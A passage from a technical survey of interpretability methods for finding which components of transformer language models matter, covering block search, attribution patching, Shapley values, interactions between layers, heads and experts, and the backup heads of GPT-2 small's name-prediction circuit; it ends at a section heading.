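A mirrored measurement averages the effect of patching a block alone with the effect of adding it after everything else has been patched. For component a of the four-component example, these effects are 1 and 7, so their average is 4, which is also a's Shapley value. The averages for the helper and the suppressor are still +3 and −3, so a mirrored measurement of a block containing both again gives 0.

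Another common assumption is heredity, which *Testing the assumptions of sequential bifurcation for factor screening* defines to mean that a factor with no important effect of its own has no important interactions either. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still uses a strong form of this rule, in which two factors can interact only if both have effects of their own. Two redundant heads are a counterexample, because neither has an effect of its own but their interaction is large.

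### Can the signs of components be known?

A simulation analyst knows the sign of each factor's effect because the factor has a meaning, such as transport speed or the number of servers. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of an arbitrary neuron or head before an experiment. Both signs also seem to be common. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in every model tested, about half of the heads or neurons together raised the chosen output measure and the other half lowered it. A random block of more than a few components would therefore usually contain both kinds.

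The sign of a single node's effect can even differ between prompts. Kramár and colleagues found this often enough that they averaged the absolute values of gradient estimates over prompts, so that positive and negative values would not cancel. Simulation analysts have a similar problem when a model has several outputs. *Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses* solves it by grouping factors that all change a given output in the same direction. For a language model, this could require a separate grouping for every prompt.

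An experimenter could use gradients to group nodes whose effects have the same estimated sign. But the gradients already rank the nodes, and the estimated signs are least reliable where the ranking is also least reliable. Choosing an output measure that can never be negative, such as the size of the change in the output probabilities, wouldn't help either, because two patches that shift the logits in opposite directions can still leave the probabilities unchanged when applied together.

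### Random sets and gradients

Kramár and colleagues' third baseline, subsampling, patches random sets of nodes instead of fixed blocks. Each run draws a pair of prompts and includes each node in the set with probability p, set to 0.01 or 0.03. A node's estimated effect is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. The effects of the helper and the suppressor no longer mask each other, because the suppressor is equally common in sets with and without the helper.

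Interactions still bias the estimate. Kramár and colleagues prove that if only pairs interact, the bias is p times the sum of the node's interactions with all other nodes. Component a has an effect of 1 and interactions that sum to 6, so its estimate is 1.06 at p = 0.01 and 1.18 at p = 0.03. A smaller p reduces the bias but makes the estimates noisier for a given number of runs. At p = 0.01, 10,000 runs include each node only about 100 times.

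Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching for most searches. It multiplies the change in a node's activation by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. This linear approximation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It can miss a node if the gradient is almost zero because an attention weight is saturated, or if the node's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, which makes small errors in the estimate matter. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed at a time.

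They compared the methods on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name Spain as the country Barcelona is in, and the nodes were neurons. Another test used a sentence from the IOI task, with each head's query, key, value and output as separate nodes. A third used an unrelated pair of text passages. For methods that scale to many prompts, they added 120 pairs of IOI prompts and 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an".

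The measure was the number of forward passes each method needed to find the K nodes with the largest true effects, counting those for the initial estimates and those for patching nodes individually, in estimated order, until all K were found. Blocks, Hierarchical and subsampling all did better than patching nodes in random order, but attribution patching clearly outperformed them, and its improved version found some of the nodes the original had missed. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Kramár and colleagues tried block sizes from 2 to 250 and hierarchies of 2 to 12 levels and kept the best settings. The comparison does not test whether any method finds redundant nodes, since the target was always the effect of a node patched alone.

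Kramár and colleagues still suggest Blocks for larger units, such as whole layers at each position of a long prompt, where a linear approximation may be poor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this caution. Attribution patching is known to work badly on the whole residual stream. Many researchers had suspected that the normalisation steps were the cause, but removing them from GPT-2 small did not improve attribution patching.

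### What replaced block search

Later work has mostly built on the gradient estimates. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how researchers extended them from components to the connections between components, then improved them by combining gradients from several points between the clean and corrupted activations. Their accuracy varies by model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), attribution and activation patching had a correlation of 0.946 in one robot-control model, but in another, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change whose measured effect was negative.

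Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to nonlinearities in the rest of the network. Their correction adds the second-order term of the approximation, which takes one more backward pass for each component. They first screen all components with ordinary attribution patching, then apply the correction only where the second-order term is large compared with the first estimate. When components are patched together, the expansion also contains a term for each pair, which approximates their interaction. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because ranking single components does not require them, and computing them all for n components would take on the order of n² calculations.

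Yan and colleagues address this gap by searching for the set of at most S components with the largest joint effect. They give each component a mask value between 0 and 1 that mixes its original activation with the replacement, and adjust all the values at once by gradient descent. Two penalties push the values towards 0 and discourage intermediate ones. The search stops when at most S values exceed 0.5.

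All masks start at 0.5, which can help find redundant components. Suppose the effect of partly patching two redundant heads is 4 · m₁ · m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are their mask values. If both values are 0, a small change in only one leaves the effect at 0. At 0.5, increasing either value increases the effect, so gradient descent can select both heads. A search that adds one component at a time gains nothing from adding the first of the two heads.

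The following results are for GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, a test of gender bias. The effect is the relative change in how probable an anti-stereotypical continuation is compared with a stereotypical one.

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Heads with the largest separate effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
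| Adding the best head at each step | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Learned masks | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

Joint selection is only slightly better than ranking heads separately when few heads are selected, but the difference can be much larger in other models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect of the top-ranked heads fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the share of heads selected grew from 10% to 40%, while the effect of the sets chosen by learned masks rose from 0.366 to 2.449.

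The results for neurons look more dramatic than they are because the measure is a ratio, which makes independent effects multiply. Two independent components that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1 and a joint effect of 3, which looks like an interaction. With up to 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, learned masks reached an effect of 68 million on another bias test, compared with 103 for the top-ranked neurons. On a logarithmic scale, these effects are about 18 and 4.6.

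Searching over whole sets of heads can work less well than ranking heads individually. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for heads whose removal makes a model's speech resemble that of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A trained classifier judged the output. Sampling and improving whole sets of heads succeeded in 23 of 42 settings. A second method succeeded in 38. It ranked heads individually, added them to a set until the classifier detected the target disorder, then dropped those that weren't needed. In 12 of the first method's 19 failures, the model produced machine-like gibberish instead of aphasic speech. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) combines the two approaches. It screens heads with a method that needs little compute, patches the best 50 individually, then checks the result by building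 a set one head at a time.

Joint selection still requires choosing the units. When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons in one pool, their method selected almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. So they merged each layer's neurons into one unit. In LLaMA-13B, this left 40 MLP blocks and 1,600 heads. On a simple arithmetic task, the best set of ten the method found contained eight heads and two MLP blocks.

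## Whole layers and experts as units

A transformer is already divided into layers, and many studies use this division as their grouping. A unit may be a whole layer, all the attention heads of one layer (an attention layer) or an MLP block. In a mixture-of-experts model, a unit may also be an expert, one of several smaller networks that take the place of each MLP block. A router selects a few experts for each token.

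### Removing a layer or an expert

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) remove an attention layer or MLP block by deleting what it adds to the residual stream, which is equivalent to replacing its output with zeros. Later layers still receive everything that earlier ones added. Activation patching is usually milder, because it keeps the part of the layer's output that is the same on both prompts.

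An experimenter can remove an expert either by dropping its output whenever the router picks it or by letting the router pick the next-best expert instead. The second method measures how much worse the substitute is, so removing an expert that has a good substitute has little effect, even if the model uses that expert constantly.

With whole layers as units, measuring every interaction takes 4,096 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and about 4.3 billion (2^32) in a model with 32 layers. At 1,000 runs per second, the larger model would take 50 days per prompt. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a higher figure for exact Shapley values with 32 layers, 32 × 2^32 evaluations, because it counts every set once for each layer. Storing and reusing the results reduces this to 2^32.

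Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of sets to measure by removing at most four neighbouring units at a time. They treated attention layers and MLP blocks as separate units, which gives 64 units in Llama 3 8B but only about 250 sets. The method assumes that distant units interact weakly and that removing larger sets reduces performance to chance, so removing one more unit changes nothing.

On six question-answering datasets, three of the 64 units (the first attention layer and the first two MLP blocks) received 29% of the total Shapley value. In Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the top three received about 37%. Removing one of these units could reduce accuracy to chance, while removing most others reduced it only slightly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out removals of larger groups inflates the values, but they expect the ranking of the units to be correct.

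Removing a single layer often does little damage to a model. In LLaMA-2-7B, *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that removing any one of 21 layers, out of 31 tested, raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token. This result does not mean that all 21 layers could be removed together.

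### Interactions between layers

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, avoided sampling by using larger units. They merged neighbouring layers into pairs, so the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B became 16 units. They measured the increase in loss for all 14,893 sets of up to six units, and calculated interactions with the same formula as for m(S). Across all four models in the study, they measured about 53,000 sets.

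| Model | Units | Interaction share | Critical units | Extra perplexity of the best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 21% to 50% | 4 | 28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 15% to 31% | 5 | 252% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 7% to 25% | 3 | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 11% to 22% | 3 | 18% |

The interaction share is the average gap between a set's effect and the sum of its units' separate effects, as a percentage of the average effect. It rises as the number of removed units grows from two to six, or from two to four for Qwen3-14B. A unit is critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. The last column compares the best block of four neighbouring units with the best set of any four units.

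Critical units, usually the earliest ones, have large negative interactions with each other. Su and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once the model has failed, removing more of it can't make the loss much worse. Between heads, a negative interaction could instead mean that the task needs both in series.

The other units have positive interactions, which are strongest between neighbours. The interactions shrink by a factor of e every 2.9 layers in Gemma and every 6.4 layers in Llama, and are close to zero beyond about 10 layers. This partly supports Zhang and colleagues' sampling method, since distant non-critical layers interact less. But a window of four units covers only two whole layers, so it misses many pairs that interact.

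Merging layers in pairs also hides some of the strongest interactions. Of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers in Llama, 16 fall inside a unit, so their interactions count as part of the unit's own effect. Moving every boundary by one layer would expose these 16 and hide the other 15. Su and colleagues also removed up to three of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B without pairing them, and found the same structure.

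When three units were removed, pair interactions explained 52% to 76% of the departure from additivity. A model that includes only single effects and pair interactions can still fail badly. Suppose that removing any one of four critical layers raises the loss by 10, and removing more of them adds nothing. Each pair then has an interaction of 10 − 20 = −10. With four single effects and six pairs, the model predicts that removing all four layers changes the loss by 40 − 60 = −20, when the loss actually rises by 10. A pairwise model of this kind chose sets of layers that were 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best sets.

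The positive interactions between neighbours are harder to explain. They persist after replacing each removed layer with its average output, so an unfamiliar residual stream is not the main cause. Similarity between the outputs of two units helps predict their interaction in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, even after accounting for distance, but only weakly in Qwen3-14B and not at all in Gemma. A positive interaction therefore does not by itself show that two neighbouring layers perform the same function.

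The interactions also depend on what replaces the removed layers. Some pruning methods replace each run of removed layers with one linear map that approximates the run's output. Using this map roughly halved the interaction share in Llama and changed which layers were best to remove. The best set of four or more units was always split into two or three separate runs without the map, but was a single block or a block and one other run with it.

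The choice of test data can matter as much. Su and colleagues removed 8 of Llama's 32 layers, chosen because they had little effect when the model processed Wikipedia text. The model then scored 27.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. When they used a few MMLU questions to choose the layers, the model scored 67.6%, close to the intact model's 68.4%. This fits the argument of *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) that the data and settings used to score layers may matter more than the search method.

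### One number per layer

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate a Shapley value for each layer. They remove random sets of layers, train a small network to predict how well each pruned model performs, and use it to predict performance for many more sets. Removing the 12 layers of LLaMA-2-7B with the lowest values gave a perplexity of 38.1, compared with 58.1 for a greedy method that at each step removes the layer whose loss does the least harm. With only three layers removed, the greedy method was slightly better, at 14.2 compared with 14.7.

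Ding and colleagues also give an example in which the two layers with the smallest separate effects, layers 10 and 27, are not the best pair to remove. Removing them gives a perplexity of 15.4535, while removing layers 10 and 11 gives 15.4279. Layer 11 has a larger separate effect than layer 27, so it must have a smaller interaction with layer 10. Su and colleagues found the opposite pattern on average, with neighbouring layers interacting most. But the two perplexities differ by less than 0.2%, and Ding and colleagues score layers on ten text samples, so the difference may be noise.

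Removing whole layers can damage a model so much that estimates of Shapley values become unreliable. Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025), in *IMPQ*, therefore make a smaller change by storing a layer's weights with 2 bits each instead of 4. They lower the precision of one layer after another, in different random orders, and record how much each layer adds to the loss. They measure the interaction between two layers by the covariance of their added effects across these orders.

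This covariance does not measure m. If only two layers interact, the one that changes second is always assigned the whole interaction, and the covariance is −m²/4, which is negative whether the layers are redundant or in series. The method still worked well for choosing which layers to keep at 4 bits, with perplexities 20% to 80% lower than the best alternative. The estimates are therefore useful for saving memory, but this result does not confirm the individual interactions.

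### The Hydra effect

A layer's measured effect can be much smaller than its contribution to the intact model, because later layers may compensate when it is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. For 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced the outputs of whole attention layers or MLP blocks at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts.

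They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the drop in the logit when the layer is patched and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though patching a layer can also disrupt later ones, which could make the total effect larger.

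In one example, patching attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top answer, while few other attention layers changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

These responses create interactions between layers. Suppose attention layer A adds 4 to the logit, and a later layer B adds 1 normally but 3 when A is patched. Then e(A) = 2, e(B) = 1 and e(A,B) = 5, so the interaction is +2. Merging A and B gives the correct joint effect but hides that B can partly replace A.

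An MLP block that cancels part of A's output also produces a positive interaction. If block M subtracts 3 when A is intact and nothing when A is patched, then e(A) = 1, e(M) = −3 and e(A,M) = 1, so the interaction is +3. Merging A and M into one unit gives only the total effect of 1, not the separate contributions of +4 and −3. The direct effects distinguish a canceling block from a backup, but the sign of the interaction does not.

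McGrath and colleagues thought whole layers were probably too coarse to capture everything relevant. For example, their measurements do not show whether the response of attention layer 20 came from one head or several. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 small might result from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled out this explanation for the effect in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

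Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found that models from several families compensate when a single head is removed, even on ordinary training text. The compensation was imperfect and varied widely between prompts, sometimes falling short of the lost effect and sometimes exceeding it. Some of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the whole residual stream when a head's output is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that other components take over a lost function. They argue that these components already oppose the removed signal in the intact model.

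Compensation is also more than a general tolerance of disturbances. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks from a vision model with making changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. The model's response depends on the block's content, not on the size of the change.

However, it does not seem to explain the positive interactions that Su and colleagues measured. They calculated how much of a removed layer's output the later layers restored, and this amount had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the pair interactions, compared with 0.72 for distance.

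Layers can also counteract each other when nothing is patched. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tend to partly reverse the output of the layer before. The cosine similarity between the vectors from adjacent layers averages about −0.2 and can be as low as −0.4. GPT-2 and Phi models do not have this pattern.

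Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's output up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer write in the direction of the removed output instead, especially early in the network.

For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 makes their sum only about 11% shorter than if they were perpendicular. The overall cancellation is therefore modest, but along some of the main directions of a layer's output, the next layer reverses almost all of that output, while along others it adds to it. Merging the two layers would hide any feature that the first writes and the second erases.

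### Experts as players

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimates Shapley values with multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. The units are single neurons in small image classifiers and 1,987 filters in an image generator. In the largest model, the 56-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x7B, the units are its 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers.

The method puts the experts in 1,000 random orders and removes them one at a time by dropping their outputs. This requires testing up to 256,000 different sets of experts. Even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits, the tests took almost nine days on one A100 GPU, or about three seconds per set.

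The tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer was important for all of them. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which its normal accuracy is about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, whereas removing the 40 with the highest values lowered it to zero. They suggest that many of the 70 are redundant, but removing experts that are irrelevant to arithmetic would give the same result. Interactions between pairs of experts could help distinguish redundancy from irrelevance. The method can estimate these interactions, but Dixit and colleagues left this for later work.

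### Interactions only within a layer

Treating layers as units hides what happens inside them. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, contains heads with opposite roles. Some researchers instead calculate interactions only among components of the same layer. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this leaves 12 × 4,095 = 49,140 interactions, few enough to measure them all.

Only 792 of the 10,296 pairs of heads are in the same layer. These exclude the pair of copying heads L9H9 and L10H6, and all 36 pairs in which a later head passes on what an earlier one detects. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they interact only through nonlinear responses later in the model.

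In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) apply this restriction to experts. Their largest model has 256 experts in each of 48 layers, so pairs within a layer make up about 2% of the 75 million possible pairs. To score a pair without removing any experts, they multiply the sizes of the two experts' router-weighted outputs for each token that activates both, then average over those tokens.

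These scores are never negative, so they cannot show that two experts cancel each other out. Two experts with opposite outputs score as high as two with identical outputs, although removing the opposite pair does not change the layer's total. The scores still improve pruning. The method would choose the same experts as an earlier method, REAP, without the pair terms. When half of the experts were removed, the full method beat REAP in every test on a software engineering benchmark, by up to 6.1%.

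*SHAPE* (2026) also scores experts without removing them, by counting how often the router activates them together. The scores are not meant to be exact Shapley values.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, studies heads within a layer. For 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra records which positions each head attends to most. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The interaction of a pair is its mutual information,

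H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B),

where H is the entropy. This measures how well one head's attention pattern predicts the other's, not what either head does to the output. Two heads can attend to the same positions but copy different information, and a head with an unusual attention pattern may have no effect at all.

The small sample is another problem, because with 500 examples no entropy can exceed ln 500 = 6.215. A record that is different for every example reaches this limit, and any two such records have a mutual information of 6.215, even if the heads are unrelated. In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads has exactly this value. Bouchaffra interprets it as high redundancy, but it may only reflect the sample size.

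The same limit could explain why every three-way interaction in the study is negative. With Bouchaffra's sign convention, three unrelated records at the limit give a three-way interaction of −6.215.

Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38. Random removal sometimes did better when fewer than about 12% of heads were removed. A head's score is its own entropy plus half of its pair interactions. If all the joint entropies are at the limit, the score ranks the heads of a layer by their own entropy alone, so the pruning result is weak evidence that the interactions matter.

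## Groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small's name-prediction circuit

A layer can contain heads that do unrelated or opposite things, so groups of heads that share a role may make better units than layers. The best-studied example is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 heads into seven groups by role. Later studies measured interactions within and between these groups, but they report conflicting effects of disabling the group that writes the answer.

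### Seven roles

An attention head computes a query at each token position, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and copies in a mixture of values, mostly from the positions whose keys match the query. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. When the only chosen route is the direct one to the logits, path patching measures the head's direct effect, whereas e is a total effect.

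The search had four main steps:

1. Find the heads with the largest direct effects on the logit difference. These are the name movers and negative name movers.
2. Find the heads that change the queries of the name movers. These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name.
3. Find the heads that supply the values of the S-inhibition heads. These are the duplicate token and induction heads.
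4. Find the heads that supply the keys of the induction heads. These are the previous token heads.

| Group | Heads | Role | Score without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy each token's identity to the next position | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Detect that a name has occurred before | 0.60 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads | 0.97 |
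| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 0.24 |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Matter more once the name movers are disabled | – |

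The last column comes from tests on the isolated circuit, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the other 118 heads with their average outputs. With all its groups intact, the circuit had a logit difference of 2.62. Knocking out the four S-inhibition heads removed almost all of this, while knocking out the three name movers removed only about a fifth, even though these heads write the answer. One of the three, L9H6, had a harmful effect, since knocking out L9H9 and L10H0 lowered the logit difference to 1.91 and knocking out L9H6 as well raised it to 2.11.

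A group of heads can also carry more than one signal. Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads with activations from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T.

P is 1 if the heads carry the correct position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the position of the other name. T is 1 if they carry the correct name, 0 if they carry an unrelated one and −1 if they carry the other name in the sentence. The position matters more than the name, but patching the group with three-name prompts disrupts both signals at once, so it cannot separate them.

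### How patching a group revealed the backups

Wang and colleagues were surprised that knocking out all three name movers in the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%. When they measured the direct effects again with the name movers disabled, other heads now pushed towards the correct name. They defined the backup group as the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2% and did not already belong to another group, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

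Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the change in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They set the outputs of the name movers to zero and recorded how much each set of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The knockout removed a direct contribution of 2.52, but the model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads made up for 1.11 of the loss, and the other heads made up for 1.17, about half of the compensation. Some of the 1.17 probably came from the negative name movers, since Wang and colleagues found that these heads became less harmful after the knockout and that L10H7 began to help.

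Because of this redundancy, patching one head at a time shows only small effects for both the name movers and their backups. The backups have little effect while the name movers are working, and other heads compensate when a name mover is patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured separate effects of +0.29, −0.47 and +0.38 for L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, for a sum of 0.20.

Comparing the group's effect with the sum of its members' effects does not reveal this redundancy, because that check detects interactions inside a group and the redundancy is between the name movers and heads outside their group. The group's effect, a 5% drop from 3.56, is about 0.18, almost the same as the sum of 0.20, although the two studies used different replacement values. Disabling the name movers and the backups together does reveal the redundancy. Gong and colleagues found that this did 1.9 times as much damage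 as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

### A head's pure effect and its interaction with the rest

Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a way to detect some of this redundancy by measuring single heads. For each head, they treat the model as two units, the head and its bypass. The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head, which includes the residual stream entering the layer and the output of the layer's other heads.

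The pure effect is the head's denoising effect, the gain from restoring only its clean output in a corrupted run. The ordinary noising effect is then

e = pure effect + I,

where I measures how much more the head contributes when its bypass is clean. Because I measures gains, its sign is the opposite of that of the interaction m between the head and its bypass, and redundancy makes it negative.

The following are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with the corrupted prompts containing three random names.

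| Head | Group | Pure effect | I | Effect e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | +0.37 | −1.25 |

L9H9's clean output raises the logit difference by 2.58 on its own, but patching the head in the intact model lowers the difference by only 0.29, so the head is largely redundant with the rest of the model. L5H5 contributes almost nothing alone but more than 1 in the intact model, because its output helps only if later heads use it to avoid the repeated name.

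Ranking heads by either measure misses part of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by each measure, and the four backups that most resemble name movers came between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by e. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by e, but L5H5 is the only one of them in the top 26 by pure effect.

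Pure effects also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of the mean.

I depends on the corrupted prompt as well as on the model. If δ_M and δ_B are the changes that the corruption makes to the head's output and to the bypass, then

I = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream. I is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, and it is usually small if the two prompts are similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues merely swapped the two names, I became small and all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. With three random names, L5H5 had the second-largest effect of any head. The choice of corrupted prompt can therefore determine whether a whole role group appears in the results.

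This also limits what some artificial benchmarks can test. Researchers often evaluate circuit-finding methods on small transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from a written program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that I = 0 for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such models.

### The circuit and the other 118 heads

Patching all 144 heads does less damage (3.68) than patching only the 26 circuit heads (4.75), because the circuit and the other 118 heads have an interaction of −2.52. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not a result of averaging.

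Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues reported. Patching all heads then leaves it at about −0.1, so the two names have nearly equal logits. This is expected, since no head still carries information about the names in the original sentence. Patching only the circuit leaves the difference at about −1.2, so the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, has the higher logit. The other 118 heads, still running on the original sentence, must be pushing the output towards that name.

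With the circuit intact, the same heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Some of them may copy any name they attend to, and these would favour the repeated name if the S-inhibition heads did not steer them away from it. The experiment does not test this explanation or show which of the 118 heads are involved.

Because of this reversal, no single figure describes the circuit's share of the task. The circuit accounts for 129% of the total effect when patched first, but 61% when patched after the other heads. Its Shapley value is about 3.49, while that of the other 118 heads is about 0.18. By that measure the 118 heads look almost irrelevant, because their helpful effect of 1.44 and harmful effect of 1.08 nearly cancel when averaged.

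The effect of the whole circuit is itself the sum of much larger quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split each head's own effect into its two parts, so that e(C) becomes three sums:

e(C) = sum of pure effects + sum of I + sum of m(S) over all S with two or more members.

With their published figures for single heads, this gives 4.75 = 3.51 + 2.15 − 0.91 for the circuit. The last term, −0.91, combines about 67 million interactions. Only a few of these have published values:

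- The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head in the circuit all have negative interactions, which sum to −3.49.
- The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover all have positive interactions, which sum to +2.62.
- The interactions of the name-mover group with L10H7 and with each of the eight backups sum to +2.58.

The other interactions must therefore sum to about −2.6. The circuit's effect of 4.75 is only 16% below the sum of its members' effects, 5.66, so someone who compared the two might conclude that the heads act almost independently.

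### What the backup group contains

Wang and colleagues grouped the eight backup heads by how they responded to a knockout, not by a shared mechanism. They found that four of the heads resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to that name's second occurrence and lowers its logit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the three name mover heads together and measured how each backup head's effect changed. This change is the interaction between the backup head and the group.

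| Head | Description by Wang and colleagues | Effect in the intact model | Effect after patching the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Resembles a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| L10H1 | Resembles a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| L9H0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | Resembles a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
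| L9H7 | Lowers the repeated name's logit | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| L11H2 | Copies the repeated name | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have interactions with the name-mover group of at most 0.02 in size, so by this measure they are not backups for it. The clearest backup is L10H2, whose effect grows sixfold. L11H2 changes the most, but part of its improvement is the loss of an initially harmful effect.

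Treating the name movers as one group may hide some interactions, because a head that looks independent of the group can be partly redundant with one of its members. For example, L10H10 has an interaction of +0.050 with L9H9 alone but −0.015 with all three name movers. Its remaining interactions, which involve L9H6 or L10H0, must therefore sum to −0.065.

The three heads also have negative values of I, which means they are redundant with something else in the model. They may overlap with each other, with other backups or with heads outside the circuit. The value of I does not show which, because the bypass treats everything else as a single unit.

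The results may differ from the original ones partly because the methods differed. Wang and colleagues selected the backup heads by direct effect and replaced activations with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used replacement activations from individual prompts. Direct and total effects can differ because a head can write more strongly towards the correct name after a knockout while later components offset the increase.

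Descriptions of roles can mislead in the same way for MLP blocks. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt, earlier researchers described the first four MLP blocks mostly as a chain, with each relying on those before it. A chain should produce negative interactions, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive one between blocks 1 and 2. Patching them separately lowered the score by 0.374 and 0.517, while patching both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is +0.216, so the two blocks overlap in function.

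### Grouping by role or by layer

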